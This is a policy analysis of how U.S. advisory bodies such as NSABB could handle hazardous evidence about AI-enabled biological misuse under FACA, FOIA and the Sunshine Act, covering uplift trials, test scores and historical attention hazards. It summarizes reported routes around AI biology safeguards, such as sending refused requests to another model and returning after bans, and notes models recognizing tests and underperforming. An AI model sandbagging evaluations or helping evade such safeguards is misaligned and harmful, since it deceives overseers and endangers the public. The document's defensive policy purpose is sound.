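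Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, illustrates the trend with a related task, designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. With the best methods of 2022, about one design in a thousand worked, so one person could not get far in a year. By 2025 about half the designs worked, and a small team could make progress cheaply. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, concludes that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. He mentions that scientists have grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, but he thinks the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one.

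The National Academies study on AI-enabled biological threats has a public task statement at about this level. The committee's task is to describe current and emerging models, assess plausible trends and recommend ways to reduce misuse.

### Test scores and controlled trials

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well someone can troubleshoot problems in a virology laboratory. In the original results, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes, the best AI model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialties. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 56% for Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, the developer's technical report on a model's abilities and risks.

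Anthropic treats a score at or above the virologists' average as notable. Its last several models have all comfortably passed that mark, so the threshold no longer helps much in telling which of them is more dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also points out that newer models increasingly recognize tests and may then underperform, so a lower score does not prove that a model is less capable.

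A model's test scores are also weak evidence of what a person could do with its help. Researchers measure that with uplift trials, and two published in February 2026 gave very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with no science background, alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, were assigned to one condition or the other and typically did a single long task. The tasks came from eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and the longest allowed 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed.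 The experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

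The AI group did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The two results are compatible because a model can answer a question on a screen but cannot hold a pipette or notice that a dish of cells looks wrong. It is less clear how long the gap will last, since both trials used models from 2025 that newer ones have overtaken. Both trials also mostly involved novices, and someone with a biology degree may get more out of a model because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

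Companies run similar trials, often with few participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial from 2024 in which 30 experts got no significant help. It also lists a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. According to Zhang and colleagues, results like that contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

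The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial cannot support the developer's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It was small, had a significant outlier and produced no statistically significant result. It also compared the two models with each other, which cannot show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

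A board member or a scientist in the audience at an NSABB meeting could make that objection without revealing hazardous information. An attacker might learn which model scores highest, but companies already advertise that. The board needs to hear such arguments about evidence, because screening users makes little sense if the models do not help and may be urgent if they do.

### Which model helps with which task

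Anthropic also had biodefence specialists try to get help from Mythos 5. They found it most useful for mastering the scientific literature and combining knowledge from different fields, but reported that it overcomplicated plans, was too optimistic at first, invented some citations and data, and was weak at coming up with new ideas.

In a defensive exercise, six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using AI models and planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. There were only six teams, but the result suggests that a capable model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least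 in planning.

In another exercise, five teams of three people used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. All five chose the same general class of biological agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic does not name the class. That seems sensible, because readers can judge the model's abilities without it, and the name would mainly help someone choosing a weapon. But Anthropic does say at which stages of an attack the teams thought the model helped most and least, and that information is closer to advice for an attacker.

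The hazard at this level is that a statement about what AI can do may point to a particular method. "AI helps non-specialists plan experiments" is harmless, but the two-page summary makes a much narrower claim about one kind of misuse, which someone could use to decide what to try first.

Scientists and companies already publish some narrow claims of this kind. Bettelheim and Owens describe a Science article listing several abilities of current models that someone might misuse, including predicting how pathogens will evolve. Kaelber discusses a biotech company's press release about using AI to redesign the protein coat of a harmless virus so it could carry treatments into the brain. Kaelber points out that someone might use a similar approach to change which organ or species another virus infects.

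### Failures of a named safeguard

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to the company's Fable 5 model for dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. An attacker could learn from this description that the safeguard exists and roughly how it works, but most attackers would discover that within minutes of trying the model.

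A failure of the safeguard is more sensitive. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company described five cases in which scientists used its models for work that could support biological weapons:

- A platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. A classifier blocked its requests for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers then set it up to send requests that Claude would refuse to another company's model. They regained access within days of a ban.
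- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on bird flu in mammals. The classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical.
- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had a newer model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
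- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and this was research on new compounds that might also become medicines.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their institutions and countries, the research techniques, and the specific agents, although it named the virus or family of viruses in the first three cases. It also did not name the company whose model answered the requests that Claude refused. The published account is enough for a board to discuss whether banned users return too easily, or whether classifiers can separate medicine from weapons work.

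The board should keep private any details that would let someone repeat the failure, such as the wording that got past a filter or the name of the model that answered. The New York Times was less careful. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in April 2026 the newspaper published answers that chatbots had given to scientists who asked about biological weapons, and named the chatbots.

Some of this secrecy can be temporary. A developer that learns of a gap in a classifier can often fix it, and the board could then discuss the failure openly. That does not work if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot change the copies people already have.

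A statistic about safeguard failures is much safer to make public than an example. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. That figure is alarming and useful to a policymaker, but it contains no instructions for getting past the safeguards.

### Designs and instructions

The most dangerous level covers the output itself: a design for a harmful organism, a working protocol, or the full transcript of a conversation in which a model supplied either. Anyone with the necessary laboratory and skills could use it directly, which makes it a data hazard in Bostrom's terms.

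Evaluators produce some of this material deliberately. One test in the Mythos 5 system card measures whether a model can design pieces of DNA that get past suppliers' checks on orders. Mythos 5 produced workable designs for two of ten target pathogens on at least one screening method; Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all ten. The card reports the number but not the designs, which stayed with the testers. The board could use the number to ask whether suppliers' checks need strengthening, and seeing the designs would not help most members answer that question.

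### Who holds the information

The exemptions for classified information and business secrets both depend on whose information it is, and information about AI often belongs to a private company.

| Information | Who usually holds it | Could the government classify it? | Could NIH treat it as a business secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trends | Nobody in particular | Hardly ever | No |
| Unpublished test scores | Companies, academic groups, government evaluators | Its own results, if they meet the criteria | A company's results, probably |
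| Which model helps with which task | Company testers, outside scientists, government evaluators | Its own findings, if they meet the criteria | A company's confidential findings |
| Failures of a named safeguard | The developer, and whoever found the failure | Its own findings, if they meet the criteria | The developer's account, probably |
| Designs or instructions | Whoever produced them | Those it made or commissioned, if they meet the criteria | A company's, sometimes |

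The same fact can therefore fall under different rules depending on who found it. Suppose a developer, a university group and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all find the same gap in a classifier. NIH could probably close a session on the developer's confidential report, and it could close one on CAISI's findings if officials had properly classified them. It would have trouble closing a session on the university group's findings, especially if the group meant to publish them, although an attacker could learn just as much from any of the three.

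Keeping a document secret also protects less when it describes a test of a public AI model than it would for most laboratory research. Someone may need only an account and an idea of what to ask to repeat the test, whereas repeating an experiment on a virus requires the virus and a laboratory.

AI companies hold some information that nobody else can reproduce. Anthropic's investigators could see users' requests, payment arrangements and attempts to disguise their location. When they examined 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions, they found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons. Axios describes the current consultations between AI companies and federal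 officials as voluntary, so a board would depend on the companies' willingness to share such records.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that public warnings can attract attackers is a message found on computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after US forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001. The message, dated 15 April 1999, was from Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, to the head of its military committee. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. Despite the weapons' danger, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". What had caught his notice was the enemy's frequent worry that such weapons were simple to make from ordinary materials.

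René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. They suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997. Cohen said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999, a month after the message.

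This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because an attacker describes the effect in his own words. But it is only one man's account. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda had also had a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, so the warnings cannot have given the group the idea of mass killing, though they may well have steered it towards germs.

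The content of the warnings matters too. Zawahiri noticed the claim that such weapons were easy to make. If NSABB held an open session on Hong and colleagues' trial, the audience would hear that only nine of 153 people had completed the core tasks after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and that result might deter an attacker. An official who wants money for biodefence has a reason to make an attack sound easy. A careful discussion of the evidence is probably safer than a warning of that kind.

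### What a board's authority adds

A stronger argument for secrecy is that a board would tell attackers which ideas experts take seriously. Suppose 100 ideas for an attack are already in print, only five of them could work, and a small group can try only one. If the group chooses at random, it has a 5% chance of picking a workable idea. Suppose a board's public agenda then lists ten of the ideas, including four of the five that could work. If the group chooses at random from the agenda, its chance rises to 40%, even though the board hasn't explained how to carry out any of the ideas.

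The numbers are invented, but they show why collecting public facts in one place can be dangerous, and why broad topics are safer. An agenda item on "AI and biosecurity" covers all 100 ideas and leaves the group's chance at 5%.

The risk of an open session depends partly on how much it would add to what others have published. Anyone can read what Anthropic's specialists think of Mythos 5. Journals publish lists of worrying abilities, and opinion writers pick out the ones that alarm them most. A session that repeated those judgments would add little. A ranking by government advisers, some of whom had heard classified briefings, would add more, because readers would assume that the board knew things the other authors did not.

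### Interest and ability

Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo were both far more interested in biological weapons than able to make them. Al-Qaeda's programme failed. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The next had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the US-led invasion began. Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and equipment, but it obtained and spread only a harmless vaccine strain.

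*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose participants were cautiously optimistic for similar reasons. They thought almost no terrorist organizations intend to use biological weapons, because terrorists usually want publicity and biological attacks are slow to become apparent and hard to attribute. A few apocalyptic groups might want to use such weapons but are too small to develop them. The participants also admitted that nobody has a good explanation for why biological attacks are so rare, so it would be unwise to rely too much on this argument.

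AI might also narrow the gap between interest and ability. In the same 1999 message, Zawahiri wrote that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. The programme failed largely because it did not find a good one. A model that could replace the specialist would make it more dangerous to draw a group's attention to biology than it was in 1999. The evidence is mixed. Mid-2025 models helped novices little in laboratory work, but a newer model helped PhD biologists match specialists in planning. The case for discussing these subjects openly is therefore weaker than it was in 1999, and it will weaken further if later trials show novices succeeding in the laboratory with AI.

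The scientists in Anthropic's five cases are a different kind of audience because they already had training, institutions and, in several cases, state support. They would hardly need a public meeting to learn that viruses can be dangerous, but they might benefit from hearing which safeguards fail.

### What defenders need

Companies that sell synthetic DNA, public health agencies, vaccine makers and rival AI developers all need some idea of what to prepare for, but few of them would be in a closed session. Many need only general information. Kaelber argues that the cornerstone of defence against AI-designed threats is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, and a health agency can work on that without learning which model helps with which step. DNA suppliers need more detail about the orders they should look for, but the government can give it to them privately.

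Outside critics also help with defense. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published in September 2026, independent reviewers examined Anthropic's judgment of a later model's chemical and biological risk. They pointed out that the newest automated test of whether the company's models could replace or speed up expert researchers dated from May, and they urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent assessments. They could do this because Anthropic had published its tests and scores. If a company gave the same information only to a closed session of NSABB, the board's few members would have to find such weaknesses themselves.

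### What silence can reveal

Secrecy can also draw attention. In the spring of 1939, physicists in the United States tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the atomic bomb project, records that leading American and British physicists agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, and papers on fission then largely disappeared from them.

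Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a form of fission in 1940. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that their governments must be working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet programme.

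The common claim that the missing papers gave the Soviet Union the idea of building a bomb goes too far. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in 1995, noted that Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary of Holloway's work (1995) says that Soviet researchers first learned of the American and German nuclear programmes from a New York Times article in 1940, so publicity alerted them before the missing papers did.

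Flyorov could draw his conclusion only because journals had published papers on fission and then stopped. NSABB would send a similar signal if it discussed an AI tool at three open meetings and then removed it from the agenda without explanation. So would a company that had always published its models' scores on a certain test but omitted the score for one new model.

Silence without such a pattern is hard to interpret. Buchanan and colleagues report that China has said nothing publicly about biological weapons since 2020, which could mean that it has started a secret programme or that its priorities have not changed. There is no report from NSABB's AI working group, but the whole board seems to be dormant, so this is no sign that the group found something alarming.

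### What to discuss openly, in private or not at all

In open session, the board could discuss general trends, published test scores, the design of uplift trials, the broad strengths and weaknesses of AI models, how often safeguards fail, and any misuse cases that a company has already described. That is enough for most of the advice the board is assigned to give. For example, members could debate in public whether companies should verify the identity of people who use their most capable models for biology, and whether the evidence justifies the burden on honest researchers.

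Board members could also agree in public on what evidence should trigger a response. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, recalls that in 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. He advised against alerting the president at once, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposes similar warning signs for AI, including evidence that someone without advanced training had used a model to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. The board could recommend what the government should do in that event without naming a model, a pathogen or an experimental problem.

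Claims that link a particular tool to a particular kind of misuse belong in a closed session, unless they are already well known. So do companies' unpublished misuse records and any failure of a named safeguard that the developer has not fixed. The law makes it easier to close a session for the records and the safeguard failures, because they will often be a company's confidential information. It helps least with claims like the one in the two-page summary. If NIH has no exemption to cite for such a claim, the board would do better to discuss the broader question in public and leave the claim out.

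To advise on policy, the members need to know what the evaluators tested, what they found and how confident they are. They do not need designs, instructions or the exact requests that defeat a safeguard. The H5N1 review was different because the government asked the board whether two particular manuscripts were safe to publish, and the members could not answer without reading the methods. If NIH asked a similar question about a particular AI-generated design or data set, some members would have to see it.

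Relying on evaluators' conclusions is risky, as Osterholm's complaint about the intelligence briefing in 2012 suggests. Members who never see the underlying material cannot easily tell whether a summary is incomplete. They could reduce that risk by asking for a second opinion from evaluators who had examined the same material separately and had no stake in the model, and by finding out where the two groups disagreed.

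## Taking the discussion to bodies the Act does not cover

FACA does not apply to a group made up entirely of federal employees. Evaluators from two federal agencies can therefore meet in private to compare what they know about an AI model without first finding a Sunshine Act exemption, and NIH could show the two-page summary to such a group instead of to NSABB. The Act also leaves out several other kinds of group, and officials can lawfully use any of them if they meet the conditions. The public loses something each time, and the government often loses its outside experts too.

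### What makes a group an advisory committee

Under the U.S. Code, a group is an advisory committee if a statute established it, or if the President or an agency "established or utilized" it, to obtain advice or recommendations. Its name makes no difference. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) lists task forces, working groups, councils and conferences among the possible names.

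It is usually clear whether an agency established a group, but it is harder to tell whether the agency "utilized" one, because officials use advice from many people. The Justice Department, for example, regularly asked a committee of the American Bar Association for its opinion of possible nominees for federal judgeships. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the question was whether the department "utilized" that committee and so had to follow FACA.

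The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the word, read literally, would cover the bar association's committee. But it would also cover almost any consultation between an official and a group with opinions, and Congress had passed the Act to deal with narrower problems, especially wasted money and biased proposals from special interests. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, treated the question as close but concluded from the Act's history that Congress did not mean to include the committee.

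The regulations in the eCFR now define a utilized committee as one whose operation the President or an agency actually manages or controls. If a university convened its own panel on AI and biology and NIH only read the report, the panel would be outside the Act. If NIH picked the panel's members and ran its meetings, the panel would probably be an advisory committee, even if it carried the university's name.

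### Groups of federal employees

The exclusion for federal employees covers only full-time and permanent part-time staff, and a committee with even one outside member loses it. Experts whom an agency appoints as special government employees evidently do not count as permanent staff, since NSABB's voting members are appointed that way and NSABB is an advisory committee under the Act.

A federal-only group could read the two-page summary immediately, because it needs no charter, notice, minutes or balance of views, and officials can choose members who already hold clearances. Anyone can still request the agencies' records under FOIA, but officials could use exemption 5 to withhold much of what the group's members wrote frankly to each other, which they generally could not do for the same comments from NSABB's members. The public might never learn that the group existed, which would at least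 avoid the signalling hazard of a closed session that NIH has to announce.

The drawback is that the members all work for the government whose policy they are examining, while many of the people who understand the newest AI models work elsewhere. Officials can invite an outsider to brief them. But an outsider who attends every meeting and helps draft the conclusions starts to look like a member, and the agency could then have trouble defending the group's exclusion from the Act.

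### Subcommittees and preparatory meetings

NIH could also keep the matter within NSABB by giving it to a subcommittee. In 2001, the General Services Administration took the position that a subcommittee reporting to a parent committee is not itself an advisory committee, even though the Act's definition mentions subcommittees. That left no legal basis for applying any of the Act's requirements to such a subcommittee. The current regulations keep the same general rule.

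A subcommittee's meetings must still follow the ordinary rules on notice and openness if it advises a federal official directly, or if the parent committee will adopt its advice without further deliberation. In every case, a designated federal officer must attend the subcommittee's meetings, and the agency must keep a list of its members.

A subcommittee could therefore read the summary in private, decide which parts were dangerous and prepare a safer version for the board to discuss in public. Outsiders would see the safer version and hear the board's debate, but would not know what the subcommittee had removed or whether it had good reason to.

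The ban on adopting a subcommittee's advice without further deliberation is sensible but works awkwardly when the evidence is hazardous. Committee members who have not seen the evidence can do little more than ask the subcommittee whether it is sure. If the subcommittee shows them the evidence, that evidence becomes a document of the full committee, and NIH needs a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

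Preparatory meetings have a similar weakness. Members could establish together what each of the five published papers found, as long as they did not deliberate. But the important claim in the summary is a judgment about how much the papers add up to, and a group of experts probably could not examine that claim for long without arguing about what NIH should do.

### Individual advice and groups that someone else runs

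An NIH official could instead telephone ten virologists and ask each about the summary. The regulations exclude meetings where officials seek individual advice, including workshops and small gatherings of experts who do not meet regularly or make recommendations together.

Telephoning ten virologists separately is quick and private, and officials do it all the time. But the virologists never hear one another's answers, so they can't correct one another's mistakes, and the official can rely on whichever answer is most convenient. In 2012 the public learned that a third of NSABB's voting members opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and why. If officials had consulted the members by telephone instead, there would have been no vote and probably no written dissent.

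Officials may also meet with an existing organization, such as a trade association, that already has views to share. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. If an industry association made the same request in a private meeting, FACA would not apply. The meeting would give the AI developers an easy way to warn the government about a hazard, but also the kind of private access that Congress complained about in 1972.

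An agency can also pay a research firm to study what AI models can do in biology, and the firm can assemble its own panel of experts to help. The panel stays outside the Act as long as the firm created it and the government does not actually manage or control it. The public can request the contract and the firm's report under FOIA, though some of the report may be withheld as confidential business information. The public has no right to the panel's minutes or a balanced membership, and might never learn who the experts were. If the agency starts choosing the experts or directing their discussions, it risks turning the panel into an advisory committee.

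Scientists can also form a committee without government involvement. Scientific American reports that after the Commerce Department ended the Census Scientific Advisory Committee in March 2025, its members set up an independent version and published their recommendations. Other scientists are forming unofficial rivals to the government's vaccine and autism committees. An unofficial NSABB could choose to meet in public or in private, and no health secretary could dismiss it. But it would have no right to classified briefings, and companies would have less reason to share unpublished results with it.

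### The Energy Department's climate panel

In the spring of 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change and asked them to review the science. The department did not announce the group, which deliberated in private.

The panel's report came out on 29 July. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, according to a Reuters report quoted in Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*. The EPA cited the panel's work 22 times, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). The fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued two weeks after the report appeared.

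The government argued that the five researchers fell under the exclusion for groups that meet to exchange facts or information with an official. It did not claim that they were federal employees or that a contractor had assembled them. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025), Judge William Young rejected the information-exchange argument, drawing on two older cases from other courts.

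In the first case, from 1975, a White House programme brought in an entirely new group of people every two weeks to exchange views with officials. The exclusion applied because the groups kept changing and produced no report. In the second, from 2006, a group had drafted an ecological assessment for the US Forest Service. The agency had expressly asked the group not to make recommendations, and the published version stated that it made none. The court still applied FACA, because the group existed to write something that would inform the agency's policy.

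Young found the climate panel much more like the Forest Service's group. The panel had a fixed membership and produced a single report. Department staff had commented on a draft, but he did not think one round of comments turned an independent report into an exchange of information. The report's conclusion also called for weighing the risks and benefits of carbon dioxide against the costs of climate action, and he wrote that describing this as a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

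The government's lawyer, John Halloran, then told the court that the government was not contesting the merits of the FACA case against the department, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026, Young entered a judgment that the panel had not been exempt.

The same test would apply to an NIH panel on AI. If NIH chose a few virologists and engineers, asked them only to establish the facts about one model, and used their report to write a policy, it would probably have created an advisory committee, even if the word "recommend" never appeared.

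The remedy matters even more for hazardous information. In September 2025 Young refused to issue an emergency order because the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision later, so the panel's report stayed in use during the case. But the department eventually had to hand over the panel's records. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, in January Young ordered the government to release some records it had withheld under exemption 5 and the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. He then ruled that disclosure had repaired the harm.

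Disclosure embarrassed the climate panel. The department's own reviewers had called its findings "misleading", according to emails described by Scientific American. A secret panel on biological misuse would also have emails and drafts, and probably nobody would have separated the dangerous passages from the rest. If a court ordered NIH to release these records, only FOIA's exemptions would protect their contents, and those exemptions do not cover the two-page summary unless officials have classified it.

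Young dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated FACA. The judgment therefore imposed nothing on the EPA, which had used the report, but anyone who challenges the agency's final decision can still raise the report's origins.

### Intelligence agencies and exemptions from Congress

FACA does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency establishes or utilizes. Since 2010 it has also exempted any committee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that the director determines cannot comply for reasons of national security. Either kind of committee could bring cleared scientists together to discuss the two-page summary without announcing the topic, date or members.

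That is the best available protection against an attention hazard. The Defense Department has no such exemption, so its Threat Reduction Advisory Committee announces even its classified meetings.

The exemption covers only committees that belong to an intelligence agency, so NIH cannot use it by inviting an intelligence officer to an NSABB meeting. A committee that did belong to one would answer that agency's questions, such as who might attempt an attack and how. NSABB's assignment also concerns rules for researchers and AI companies, who would have to follow a policy without knowing what evidence supported it or whether anyone had disputed it. Experts without clearances, including many of the people who build and test AI models, could not take part.

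Congress can exempt any other committee, since the Act applies "except to the extent" that the law establishing a committee "specifically provides otherwise". A commission that Congress created to study AI and national security would therefore have to follow FACA, despite the sensitivity of its subject, unless Congress expressly exempted it.

The words "to the extent" also allow a partial exemption. Congress could keep the rules on membership, charters and yearly reports for NSABB but relax the rules on agendas and papers for a defined class of biological information. NIH describes NSABB as a federal advisory committee, and nothing suggests that Congress has excused it from any part of the Act. A partial exemption would deal with the two-page summary more honestly than disguising the board as something else. Much would depend on how Congress defined the class, because a loose definition would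 let officials hide criticism as well as hazardous information.

### The National Academies

In 1997 Congress exempted the committees of the National Academy of Sciences from FACA and gave them separate rules. These rules, set out in the U.S. Code under *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, also cover the other bodies that make up the National Academies. An agency may not use advice that a committee provides under an agreement with the Academy unless the Academy has followed the rules.

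The Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints and give the public a chance to comment on them. It must try to balance the membership and avoid conflicts of interest, and must disclose any conflict it considers unavoidable. When a committee meets to gather data from outsiders, it must open the meeting to the public and make the outsiders' written materials available, unless a FOIA exemption applies.

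The committee's other meetings can be private without any exemption. The Academy only has to publish a brief summary afterwards that lists the members present, the topics and the materials. It must also publish the final report, or a shortened version if the full one contains exempt information, and later name the outside experts who reviewed the draft. (GAO gave much the same list in a 1998 report on how the Academy was carrying out the new rules.)

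This fits hazardous information much better than FACA does, but it has an odd gap. If NIH officials presented the two-page summary to an Academy committee, they would be outsiders supplying data, so the session would have to be open unless a FOIA exemption covered the summary. If the committee's members noticed the same connection between the five papers themselves, they could discuss it in a closed meeting.

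However, the members could not easily pass on the connection between five published papers in secret. The Academy may cut a passage from the public version of its report only if a FOIA exemption covers that passage, and probably none covers this one. The members would have to publish the connection or omit it from the report. Omitting it might be the right decision, but NIH would then be paying for a report that lacked the committee's most dangerous finding.

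The agency must not manage or control the Academy committee. In 2012 Osterholm complained that NIH, which had funded the H5N1 research, also chose the speakers at the meeting that reviewed it. An Academy committee chooses its own speakers, but NIH would lose some control over timing and scope. The Academy also has to appoint a new committee for each study, so the arrangement suits a broad question better than an urgent one.

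A standing advisory committee can question officials several times a year about what they did with its last piece of advice, which an Academy committee usually cannot do after finishing its report. The Academies do offer advice on long-term priorities, and officials who defend the recent cuts to advisory committees sometimes point to them. NASA lost six of its 11 committees, but its head of science, Nicola Fox, told Nature that the agency still gets advice in many ways, including through the Academies' surveys of scientists' priorities.

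### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) approved a new policy on high-risk biology on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The policy bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy also bans or restricts funding for some research abroad.

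Work done only on a computer is largely outside the ban. Scientists may build AI models and use them to design new kinds of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If they then propose to make an agent they designed on a computer, the policy applies to the proposal.

The policy's definition of negative consequences includes information hazards, and scientists who apply for funding must consider the informational risks of their work. Officials therefore recognized that information can do harm by itself, yet they exempted computational research, which produces only information. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because biologists use computational models for a great deal of harmless work, and a ban broad enough to cover the dangerous designs might also cover much of that work.

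For AI, the policy instead provides that OSTP will convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no power to approve or stop anything, so Nextgov overstates its role by describing it as an oversight body that will review how the technology is used. The policy also sets no deadline, requires no report, and does not list the group's members.

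If every member is a federal employee, as "interagency" suggests, FACA will not apply. The group could then discuss the two-page summary at its first meeting without telling anyone. In 2024 the government gave NSABB the job of finding ways to reduce the risks of computational biology, with open meetings as the default. The new policy gives the subject to officials who can work entirely in private, and it gives NSABB no role. OSTP could still consult the board, which takes questions from across the government, but is not required to. No announcement of a meeting of the interagency group had come to light by early December.

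### The new review body

The policy gives more detail about a second body, the independent third-party review body. It will examine proposals that might amount to dangerous gain-of-function research before an agency funds them. The funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up a single body to serve them all.

A scientist whose project might fall under the ban first assesses the project's risks and benefits with a review group at their institution. An agency considering the project for funding then sends the new body the full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The body should give the agency its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited case, and the agency then decides. Each year the body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects do not need review.

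The members will be "officials and subject matter experts" in 13 listed fields, from microbiology and ethics to cybersecurity and law enforcement. AI is not on the list, though the body can add other fields. The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must let intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies contribute information.

The body must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may leave out anything that might compromise national security or the safety and security of research, as well as confidential business information, intellectual property and sensitive personal details. The funding agencies also write yearly reports, but send them only to OSTP, the national security adviser and the White House budget office.

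### Whether FACA covers the review body

The policy does not mention FACA. It directs the new body to write a charter and procedures "consistent with applicable law", which leaves open whether FACA applies.

Whether the Act applies depends mainly on who the members are. It does not apply if they are all permanent federal staff. A "third-party" body of experts and officials could meet that condition, even though the name suggests outsiders, because the experts could be full-time government scientists such as virologists. If even one member comes from a university or a company, the Act very probably applies, because federal agencies will have established the group and will receive its recommendations.

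The government could argue that the body is mainly operational. The regulations exclude committees whose primary job is to make or carry out decisions under a statute or presidential directive. The audits look operational, and the policy allows funding for these projects only after the body has reviewed them and made a recommendation. Still, the agency makes the decision, and Congress meant the 1972 Act to cover groups that advise decision-makers.

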